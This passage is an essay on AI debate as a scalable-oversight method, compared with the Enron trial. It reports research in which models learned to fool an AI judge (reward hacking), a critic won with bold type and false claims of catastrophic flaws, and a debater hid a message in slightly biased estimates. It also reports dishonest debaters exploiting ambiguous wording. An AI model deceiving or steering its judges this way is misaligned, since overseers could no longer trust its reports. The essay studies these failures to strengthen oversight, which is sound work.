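This works only if the claim breaks into parts, at least one of which must be false if the whole is false. The critic must also be able to find a false part, which here requires adding up the invoices itself. Finally, the judge must be able to check the remaining part. If the last invoice is forged, the judge will confirm a false total. Irving and colleagues noted that a debate over whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

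Irving and colleagues used a similar example, in which the debaters count prime numbers and the judge finally tests one number. They also proved that, with perfect play, debate can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check a finished answer is limited to a class called NP, which most computer scientists believe is smaller. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so a critic can always find the false half.

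### Cross-examination

Most arguments, unlike invoices with exact totals, use words whose meaning can shift. *Writeup* describes experiments with human debaters that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

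Free-form debates did not reliably work, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. When the researchers made each round focus on one disputed claim, as in the invoice example, dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air. A debater could switch meanings depending on which part of the argument the critic attacked.

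Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination, in which the critic questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to the later arguments, so it cannot choose a meaning to suit them.

They illustrated it with a debater who claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To get to five, the debater counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second group contains only 7, not two primes. The critic asks the copy which meaning it intends, then attacks the part of the claim that this answer makes false. If different copies give different answers, the critic shows the judge the contradiction.

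Because people can't be copied like software, the researchers suggested substitutes for copying in human debates, such as having a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answer the question. They also found that, in theory, cross-examination lets debate settle questions in NEXP, a class that contains all of PSPACE. That result again assumed unlimited computing power.

### Errors that neither side can find

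Suppose the critic in the invoice debate has never seen the invoices and knows only, from a bank statement, that the total is $9,000 too high. It is right that the claim is false, but it has to guess which half to deny in each of the ten rounds. If the claimant has put the whole error into one invoice, the critic will find that invoice in only one of every 1,024 debates on average.

In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often deliberately make arguments containing an error that neither debater could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was false. They called these obfuscated arguments. Cross-examination does not help, because the debater who made the argument does not know where the error is either.

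Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Computers can quickly prove that such a number has smaller factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who claims it has none can pick a number X of suitable size and argue that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false. To know which, the critic would have to narrow down where the factors are, and if it could do that repeatedly, it could factor the number.

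Barnes and Christiano also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and asserts both "A is true" and "A implies F". If A is true, then "A implies F" is false. If A is false, then "A is true" is false, while "A implies F" counts as true in formal logic. Exactly one assertion is therefore false, and nobody in the debate can tell which. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, and still only one is false.

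A smaller argument shows how badly this affects the critic. Take an argument of 100 steps, one of them wrong, where each step would itself need a long argument to check. The critic can only guess, and the judge examines the step it picks. The critic finds the error in 1% of debates, so the dishonest side wins the other 99%. If the debaters repeat the debate n times and the critic guesses afresh each time, its chance of finding the error at least once is:

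1 − 0.99ⁿ

If one of an argument's 100 steps is wrong and each debate tests one random guess at which, the chance of finding the error is about 10% after ten debates and takes 69 debates to reach 50%. The judge would do better to check all 100 steps in order, so the debate saves no work. If 20 of the steps were wrong, ten guesses would find an error 89% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust only arguments that are short enough to search for errors, or that would be wrong only if they contained many errors.

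It might seem that the judge could simply believe a critic who says that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest critic can say this about a true argument. Whenever the judge checks a step of the true argument, it passes, and a step of the false one almost always passes too. Small doubts also add up. If a dishonest critic persuades the judge that each of 100 independent steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is:

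0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA-2048 example would fool anyone in practice, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. They were more worried about physics, where they believed they could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. An expert may sense that an argument is oddly messy but be unable to justify that feeling to someone without the same experience. Their evidence was limited, though, because they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors in these arguments.

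### Writing out every step

One solution is to make the claimant write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that the critic then no longer needs unlimited computing power. It can go through the steps, predict how a person would judge each one, and point to one that a person would reject. The judge consults a person only about that step.

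"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that, under suitable assumptions, the honest side can win with not much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is. The method is called doubly-efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge.

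"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" uses as its main example an AI system that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but paying lawyers to read every draft during training would be far too expensive. In a doubly-efficient debate, a lawyer would read only a small, fixed number of sentences, because an AI critic would have searched the rest.

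The weakness of this approach is the length of the written argument. An AI system may reach an answer by a fairly short chain of reasoning that people cannot follow. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version people can check may be so long that the system could never write it out. The 2018 version of debate avoids this problem by requiring the claimant to spell out only the part the critic attacks, but that also makes obfuscated arguments possible.

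When the claimant does write everything out, the judge can ignore almost all of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge must read. They treated a calculation as a network of simple operations, each with two inputs and one output. The claimant writes down the output of every operation, and the critic names one that is wrong. The judge reads the number of that operation, its claimed output and its two inputs. Every output is a single bit (a 0 or a 1), so for a calculation with s operations the judge reads at most this many bits:

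log₂(s) + 3

For 1,048,576 operations, this comes to 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and doubling the number of operations adds only one more. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits.

These figures make the judge's job look easier than it would be in practice. Twenty-three bits is about three letters of text, and a person checking one step of a legal argument needs to read enough of the surrounding text to understand it. The calculation also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it does not apply when the critic cannot find the error.

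### Replacing accusations with estimates

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, first published in 2025, meant to keep debates short without requiring the critic to locate the error. A prover divides its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim. The prover also earns points by predicting how the estimator's new estimates will conflict with its earlier ones.

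Consider again the false argument with one hidden error in 100 steps. The estimator says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one step is wrong, so each step is 99% likely to be right. Suppose that the prover picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low. It scores 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 if the step is true and 0 − 0.99 = −0.99 if it is false. Its average score is:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

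In the 2018 version of debate, the critic lost when neither side could find the error. In this version, the prover can benefit only if it can locate the error, so it gains nothing from hiding it.

But a dishonest estimator can give the same answer when all 100 steps are true, claiming that one unknown step is wrong and that the conclusion is therefore false. The honest prover can pick any step, say that 99% is too low, and score 0.01. A false argument would score only slightly less, so the two are hard to tell apart by score, and the protocol rejects the true argument as a precaution.

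Some arguments do not have this problem. Suppose that 80 of 120 studies found that a drug works, and the prover claims that a majority did. To deny this, a dishonest estimator must count at least 20 of the 80 as wrong. Even if it spreads the errors evenly, it can rate each study at most 75% likely to be right. The honest prover can challenge any of the 80 and score 0.25, 25 times the score in the argument with 100 necessary steps.

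Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. In the drug example, ρ is 4, because a 25% chance that each favourable study is wrong can be enough to overturn the majority. For an argument with 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion.

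"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest prover can guarantee itself a positive score against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim. It also proves that an estimator with only moderately more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep that prover's score low, even when the argument is unstable. Instability can therefore cause the protocol to reject true answers, but not to accept false ones.

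The protocol may reject important arguments. A mathematical proof, for example, often fails if a single step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested checking the mathematics with formal proof software such as Lean, and using debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. A prover can also look for a more stable argument for the same conclusion, but one may not exist.

The guarantee also covers only average scores over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so a real debate would have to split a claim into a few parts at a time rather than 100. People's judgments may contain systematic errors, which the protocol does not remove. The main theorem in an earlier version of the theory was wrong, and the researchers fixed it by changing the definition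 of stability.

### Whether debate helps weaker judges

The first experiment was promising but very simple. Irving and colleagues used a program that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% on its own and 88.9% when two debaters competed to influence its answer.

Experiments with language had mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. These experiments mostly used models not trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain from such training, after an earlier attempt had produced no significant gain.

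More recent experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, whether or not that answer is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both methods on people judging claims about COVID-19. Debate made their judgments more accurate than consultancy did. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and by 9.9% after debate.

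Carro and colleagues had 507 people and several AI models judge debates about little-known developments in science and technology. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. Each spoke three times, in at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. The table gives some of the results.

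| Judges and method | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| People, debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Debate helped people noticeably, but their score of 57.6% was not much better than the 50% they could expect from guessing, and far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues had wanted. The 507 people were spread over five experiments, about 100 in each, and a group of 100 guessers could easily reach 57.6%. The researchers said that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain was not statistically significant, and neither was the fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy.

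The researchers also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate. When all the judges on a panel were the same model, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. On panels of different models, the reverse was true. The assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute may therefore hold for some panels and not others.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested debate on code and logic problems, helps to explain why results vary so much. Debate beat consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In two pairings of models, debate made no difference, and the judges checked answers much less often once they had a critic. Letting the debaters reply to each other added nothing measurable, because one independent critique gave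 most of the benefit. This is evidence against the idea that debate's strength comes from many rounds of narrowing, at least on problems of this size.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extended the tests to mathematics and found that debate helped only if the judge was already capable enough. Successful pairings included Claude Opus 4.6 as debater with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. These judges were only somewhat weaker than the debaters, so the results are weak evidence about how debate would work with a person judging a far more capable system.

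None of these recent tests trained the models, although the 2018 proposal was about training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton described a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind that did. A model solved competition mathematics problems, and an AI judge decided whether to reward each solution. When the model trained alone, its rewards kept rising, but its true accuracy soon peaked and fell because it was learning to fool the judge. When a second model criticised each solution, true accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there.

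Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. For example, if those two methods had reached 60% and 80% accuracy, debate would have reached about 69%.

The critic also learned to fool the judge with bold type, capital letters, and claims that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton could tolerate some of this, because they wanted only the first model's solutions and would discard the critic after training. But they had to limit the length of the critic's visible argument, because in early tests without a limit, its tricks worked so well that accuracy collapsed. The limit may exclude some valid criticisms that take longer to explain, and the judge could then miss subtle errors.

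## How far the trial supports the one-flaw assumption

At first sight, the Enron trial looks like a success for the idea behind AI debate. The jurors, who included a teacher, a school principal and the owner of a roofing company, could not have audited Enron. The prosecution called no accounting expert and mostly asked them to decide what Skilling and Lay had said and what they had known at the time. After 56 days of proceedings, by the Department of Justice's count, the jurors agreed on all 34 verdicts.

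There are good reasons to take the verdict seriously. Other investigators also found that Enron's accounts were false. The jurors rejected some of the charges, acquitting Skilling on nine counts. The defendants also had skilled and expensive lawyers who could attack any part of the case, so a weak accusation had a fair chance of failing.

An experiment with human debaters gives the assumption some further support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could quote from it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard only one person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters showed judges only 3.5% of the story on average, just as the Enron jurors saw only a small fraction of several hundred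 million pages. But when AI systems replaced the human debaters, judges did no better with debate than when they heard one side, partly because the systems of the time chose poor quotations.

The trial differed from AI debate in several ways that affect how much it can show.

| Feature | AI debate | The Enron trial |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The debaters narrow one question to a part that settles it | Prosecutors chose which wrongs to charge |
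| Positions | Each debater picks its answer and may agree with its opponent | Prosecutors accused and the defence denied |
| Effect of one flaw | The debater who made the flawed claim loses | One doubtful element defeats a count, but other counts survive |
| Finding the flaw | The critic is about as capable as its opponent | Investigators used subpoenas and insiders |
| Last step | The judge can check it | Jurors often had to decide whom to believe |

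### A different question

For much of the case, prosecutors charged Skilling and Lay with lying to investors, a separate wrong from false accounting, so jurors did not have to rule on most of Enron's deals. The prosecutors did not prove Enron's accounts false by finding one bad entry in them.

In the invoice debate, the total can be wrong only if at least one invoice is wrong, so each smaller question helps to settle the original one. Lay's remark about buying stock has no such connection to Enron's accounts. He could have misled employees about his share sales even if the company's books were accurate, or told them the whole truth while Fastow falsified the books.

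Prosecutors could reply that the legal question was whether the two men had deceived investors, and that false accounts were only one way to do that. This is a good defence of their approach. Someone supervising an AI system might also care more about whether it lied than about whether all its calculations were right. But a judge in an AI debate has to choose between two answers, and learning that a debater is dishonest does not show which answer is right.

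Parts of the trial were more like a debate. For jurors who accepted the accounting rule on sales, the profit from Cuiaba was false if Skilling had promised Fastow that LJM1 would not lose money. But nobody had recorded the conversation, so the jurors could not check whether Skilling had made the promise and had to decide which man to believe.

Enron's use of reserves to raise its profit is a better example, because witnesses for both sides agreed on the accounting rule and left jurors to decide what Skilling had ordered. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method that aims for this kind of agreement. AI systems work together to reduce a dispute to a simpler point that a weak judge can verify, instead of competing to persuade the judge. The defense expert's admission helped the prosecution in this way, though Skilling's lawyers did not intend it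 to.

### What one lie proves

Proving one lie leaves most of a complex deception unexamined. Skilling's attempt to sell shares on 6 September contradicts the reason he gave the SEC for selling, but it does not show whether the Raptors were independent companies. Even a false entry may affect only a small part of the accounts. Proving that the $14 million taken from reserves was false profit would not have shown jurors whether the other $965 million that Enron reported for 2000 was real.

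Irving and colleagues wrote that a debater needs to expose only one bad argument, even if its opponent has made several. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. The one-flaw rule makes sense if the conclusion needs every step, but it works badly if the conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence, since each piece may be doubtful while the whole is convincing. For such cases, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that a critic can attack a weak piece only if the other debater has overstated it. They wanted experiments on this because people often judge such arguments badly.

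Enron's claim to be a healthy company rested on many deals and divisions, so one sham sale would not have refuted it. The case against Skilling also had independent parts. The government told the Supreme Court that any one of five schemes could support his conspiracy conviction, so he had to answer all five.

Jurors may also have concluded more from the lies than each one proved. An old legal maxim, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"), lets them reject all of a witness's testimony if the witness lied about part of it. Juror Wendy Vaughan said in a report on Rediff that she had badly wanted to believe the defendants, but parts of their testimony made her question their character. According to NZ Herald, jurors said they had to disregard the two men's claim that they had thought Enron was healthy. The appeals court also gave Skilling's word no weight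 when nothing else supported it.

Some distrust of a liar is reasonable. Suppose that a juror thinks an executive is 50% likely to have committed fraud. The juror also thinks that 60% of fraudsters would lie about a share sale, but only 20% of honest executives would, perhaps out of embarrassment. If the executive lies about a sale, the chance that he committed fraud rises to:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

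The lie is useful evidence, but it still leaves one chance in four that the executive is innocent of fraud.

AI debate comes close to the maxim but does not justify it. Irving and colleagues would let a judge punish a debater for a misleading statement that its opponent exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. The punishment is meant to train debaters not to mislead, and does not imply that everything else the debater said was false.

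The 2023 experiment with short stories shows why the difference matters. The researchers dropped the rule that a debater caught lying automatically loses, because even honest debaters sometimes misread the story. Judges usually turned against an obvious liar anyway, which sometimes led them to the wrong answer. At least one debater defending the right answer lied on purpose because lying seemed likely to help.

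The Enron jurors do not seem to have applied the maxim mechanically, since they disbelieved Skilling and still acquitted him on nine counts. According to the Honolulu Advertiser, Freddy Delgado, the school principal, told reporters there was "too much evidence that interlinked". If he described their reasoning accurately, they relied on many pieces of evidence that agreed. That is a sounder basis for a verdict than one exposed lie, but it makes the trial a weaker example of one flaw defeating a complex argument.

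### The burden of proof

The defence was the side that needed only one flaw, because it could defeat a count by raising a reasonable doubt about any one element.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that a count has four independent elements and a juror thinks each is 95% likely to be true. The chance that all four are true is:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

If the defence then persuades the juror that the defendant is only 50% likely to have known that his statement was false, the chance becomes:

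0.95³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.43

The defence has nearly halved the strength of the count without disputing the other three elements.

In practice the elements are rarely independent. An accountant's testimony that he had released reserves on Skilling's orders helped prove both that the profit was false and that Skilling knew it. If the four elements were either all true or all false, the chance that all four were true would stay at 95%. Jurors are also unlikely to multiply probabilities, so a juror who feels 95% sure of each element may convict without noticing that the chance of all four being true could be as low as 81%.

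Kroger, who worked on the Enron Task Force from 2002 to 2003, wanted to make the prosecution's task easier. *Enron, Fraud, and Securities Reform* (Kroger, 2005) proposes making negligence by executives of public companies a crime. Prosecutors could then convict an executive who should have known the truth without proving that he did know it. That would remove the element that gave them the most trouble at the Enron trial, but it would also expose careless executives to criminal prosecution.

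Having many counts partly makes up for having to prove many elements. If prosecutors bring five independent counts and each has a 43% chance of success, their chance of winning at least one conviction is:

1 − 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.94

Jurors may also suspect that so many accusations cannot all be baseless, or settle a disagreement by convicting on some counts and acquitting on others. But having many counts helps prosecutors less when the counts depend on the same evidence, because a juror who distrusts Fastow will distrust him on every count. The verdicts suggest that Skilling's counts were closely related, since all his acquittals were for insider trading. Richard Scrushy's acquittal also showed that many counts do not guarantee a conviction.

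An AI critic that could make 28 objections and win if any one succeeded would have a similar advantage, even against a true answer. Irving and colleagues' version of debate prevents this by making each debater follow a single line of argument. A debater that switches to another line admits defeat.

### Who finds the flaw

The Enron Task Force had been investigating for four years when the trial began. It could issue subpoenas, and it interviewed hundreds of witnesses. Hueston wrote that suspects in white-collar cases tend to stay silent together when an investigation seems to be failing, and that prosecutors then offer their most generous deals to get someone to talk. Even with its powers, the Task Force had almost given up on charging Lay before it compelled Glisan to testify.

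AI debate assumes a critic that can find the flaw without any of this. Its supporters can answer that an AI critic starts from a much better position than a prosecutor, because it can be a copy of the system it is criticising, with the same skills and knowledge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* makes this point by comparing debate with litigation, where critics complain that one side often has better lawyers, more money and secret evidence. Developers can avoid some of these problems by using the same model on both sides. A copy also cannot refuse to testify for fear of prosecution, as many of Enron's former employees may have done.

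This is an advantage, but a copy doesn't help if the original cannot identify where its argument goes wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what developers would need to rely on debate, still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among its requirements. Such arguments caused little trouble in the experiment with short stories, but that was an easy test because the debaters could usually settle a point by quoting the text.

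The skill gap between the judge and the debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. When they held the skill gap constant, debate succeeded more often than the other three games, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

Much like a debater facing an obfuscated argument, Enron's early critics had good reason to doubt its profits but could not say which entries were false. According to Econlib, the investor James Chanos worked out from Enron's cash flow that its finances were probably getting worse while it reported profits, and he found its notes on "related party transactions" cryptic. In September 2000 the Wall Street Journal's Texas edition suggested that Enron would have lost money in the second quarter without its unrealised mark-to-market gains.

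### Gladwell's "Open Secrets"

In "Open Secrets", a January 2007 New Yorker article, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued that Enron had disclosed much of what it was doing but that its disclosures were too hard to read. He distinguished between puzzles and mysteries. As Grammich (2007) summarised the idea in *Gladwell on Enron*, in a puzzle someone responsible has deliberately withheld information, whereas in a mystery it is much harder to decide who is to blame. Gladwell thought Enron was better treated as a mystery, and he questioned Skilling's conviction and long sentence.

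Gladwell's most striking evidence was the volume of paper. Talking Biz News' *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story* (2007) quotes his estimate that Enron had about 3,000 SPEs, each with more than 1,000 pages of documents. Someone reading 200 pages a day would need about 41 years to read all three million pages, so publishing them would hardly have helped investors. The law professor Steven Schwarcz argued more generally, in *Rethinking the Disclosure Paradigm in a World of Complexity*, that some financial deals are so complex that a company's disclosure of them to investors is bound to be imperfect.

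Events before the bankruptcy give Gladwell considerable support. Kroger recounts that large investors such as Janus and Fidelity quietly sold millions of Enron shares in the spring of 2001. When Skilling resigned that August, Wall Street Journal reporters looked at Enron's quarterly reports and soon found huge, confusing deals with an unnamed related party. Yet that autumn the 15 largest Wall Street firms covering Enron were all recommending its stock.

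Kroger blamed this partly on conflicts of interest. The analysts' employers earned fees from the companies the analysts covered, so an analyst gained little by looking for problems. Debate should help with this kind of failure, because a critic is rewarded only for exposing its opponent's mistakes.

But Kroger also shows why careful readers could see that something was odd without being able to find out what it was. Enron's reports did not name the related parties or the executives involved, or explain what the deals were for. Enron also kept moving businesses between divisions, so readers could not follow a division's results over time.

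Joe Nocera, a New York Times columnist, answered that prosecutors had charged Skilling and Lay with hiding things out of sight, not in plain sight. He pointed to a conference call for which staff had written remarks about EBS's troubles into Skilling's script, and said Skilling had left them out. Investors could not have discovered this from Enron's filings, nor could they have discovered Skilling's alleged promise to Fastow or his orders about reserves. Nocera's answer defeats most of Gladwell's defence of Skilling, but not Gladwell's point that publishing more pages about the SPEs would have helped very little.

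On his blog, Gladwell challenged readers to explain in plain language which accounting rules Skilling had broken to deserve 24 years in prison. Hueston replied that Skilling had told EBS employees how bad things were and then told analysts the opposite eight days later. He also cited the Global Galactic list, which he said recorded side deals that clearly broke accounting rules.

*Reacting to Gladwell's Enron article*, a blog post sympathetic to Skilling, complains that Hueston largely avoided the question. Hueston indeed named no accounting rule in his first example, but he did not need to, because courts have held since *Simon* that an executive can commit fraud without breaking a specific accounting rule. The post also says that only Fastow testified that Skilling knew about Global Galactic, which overlooks Glisan's testimony. It defends EBS by pointing out that video on demand later became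 a valuable business. That makes Skilling's investment look more sensible but has no bearing on whether he described the division's results honestly in 2001.

If Gladwell were right, Enron would be a better case for AI debate. Three million pages that nobody has time to read are like a long list of invoices, and an AI critic could read them all and show the judge the one that matters. Debate helps much less with a private promise that appears in no document. The prosecutors depended heavily on insiders to reveal such secrets, so their success is only weak evidence that debate can cope with complexity that everyone can see.

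### Steering a judge with true statements

A judge can reach the right verdict in a debate and still leave with an impression that one debater planted. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who correctly says that it is unsafe also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. This debater can win with true evidence chosen to hint at poor maintenance.

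Holland and colleagues proved that something similar can happen in a form of doubly-efficient debate. At each step of a long calculation, one debater estimates the probability that the next bit will be a 1. The critic makes its own estimate and can object if the two differ too much. The debater can send a hidden one-bit message by raising every estimate slightly to send a 1, or lowering every estimate slightly to send a 0. If each change is smaller than 1/(16d), an honest critic will almost never have grounds to object, and the debater will win about as often as it would with honest estimates. Here d is at least 150, and larger for calculations that are more sensitive to small errors.

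If each estimate changes by Δ and the calculation has T steps, the information in the debate about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the whole message is out. For d = 150, the change must be smaller than 1/2,400. The number of steps needed for Δ²T to reach 1 is then about:

2,400² = 5,760,000

So the theorem guarantees only a very slow leak. Choosing between whole pieces of evidence can reveal far more. In a simpler example from the same paper, a program searches a list at random for any marked item. Depending on a hidden fact, either a quarter or three quarters of the marked items are in the second half of the list. The program always returns a correct answer, but the position of a single item is enough to raise an observer's confidence about the hidden fact from 50% to 75%.

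These results measure how much a judge could learn, not whether the judge would believe anything false. Learning a true fact about the bridge's maintenance may do no harm, but a debater could use the same freedom to create whatever impression it liked.

Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by also letting the critic object when the estimates drift in one direction over many steps. Checking 100 steps together can catch a drift about a tenth the size of the smallest one that checking a single step would catch. In their model, a debater whose estimates drift by more than the new limit wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least three in five. The judge has to do more work, and the remedy covers only a steady drift, not a clever choice of evidence.

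The prosecutors in the Enron trial also presented true facts that did little to prove their charges, such as the workers' lost savings and Skilling's investment in Photofete, his former girlfriend's company. Lay had used the same technique on his employees when he mentioned buying stock but left out his much larger sales.

An opponent can often supply the missing facts, as Hueston did when he questioned Lay about those sales. But debate does not reward an AI critic for correcting an impression that does not affect who wins. Courts rely partly on the trial judge, who may exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if the danger that it will mislead jurors or unfairly prejudice them substantially outweighs its value as proof.

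*Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* suggests borrowing such rules for AI. Developers could train debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or have a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees them. This could work for crude appeals to emotion, but a mediator would find it much harder to notice that a series of true and relevant facts had been chosen to mislead. The Photofete evidence reached the Enron jury even though Rule 403 was in force.

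### What would count as the right answer

A verdict cannot serve as ground truth, a known right answer that researchers can check results against. In the experiment with short stories, the right answer was the one the question's writer had marked, though the debaters rated about 10% of the marked answers as completely ambiguous.

Enron's own correction of its accounts, along with the investigations by its directors and the bankruptcy examiner, provides strong evidence from outside the trial that the accounts were seriously false. Whether Skilling and Lay knew they were deceiving investors is a separate question, and no outside investigation settles it nearly as well. Candid records from the time would be the best check, and truthful testimony from Causey, who worked with both men on the accounts, would also help. The appeals court provided a weaker check, because it reviewed the strength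 of the trial evidence and could not tell whether the witnesses had been honest.

The acquittals don't show what the right answer was either. *Parallels between AI safety by debate and evidence law* points out that the standard of reasonable doubt works somewhat against finding the truth, because the law prefers punishing too few people to punishing too many. So Skilling could have traded on inside information despite the nine acquittals. The jurors also had an aim besides finding the truth. They told reporters that they wanted their verdict to send a message, according to the Sun Journal.

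Even if every conviction was correct, one trial cannot show whether the prosecutors' method separates guilty executives from innocent ones. Honest executives at a bankrupt company might also have made optimistic remarks, sold shares and forgotten awkward conversations. Most of the defence's practice juries voted to convict, which may mean that the evidence was very strong or that a Houston jury would have convicted almost any former head of Enron.

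A better test would use equally complex cases in which the researchers knew whether the accusation was true. Some juries would hear a true accusation and others a false one, and in each group some would hear the full accounting evidence and others a short case about lies. If the short case led to more convictions of the guilty but not of the innocent, that would be good evidence that simplifying a dispute helps weak judges find the truth. Experiments on AI debate already do part of this by making one side defend an answer that the researchers know is wrong.
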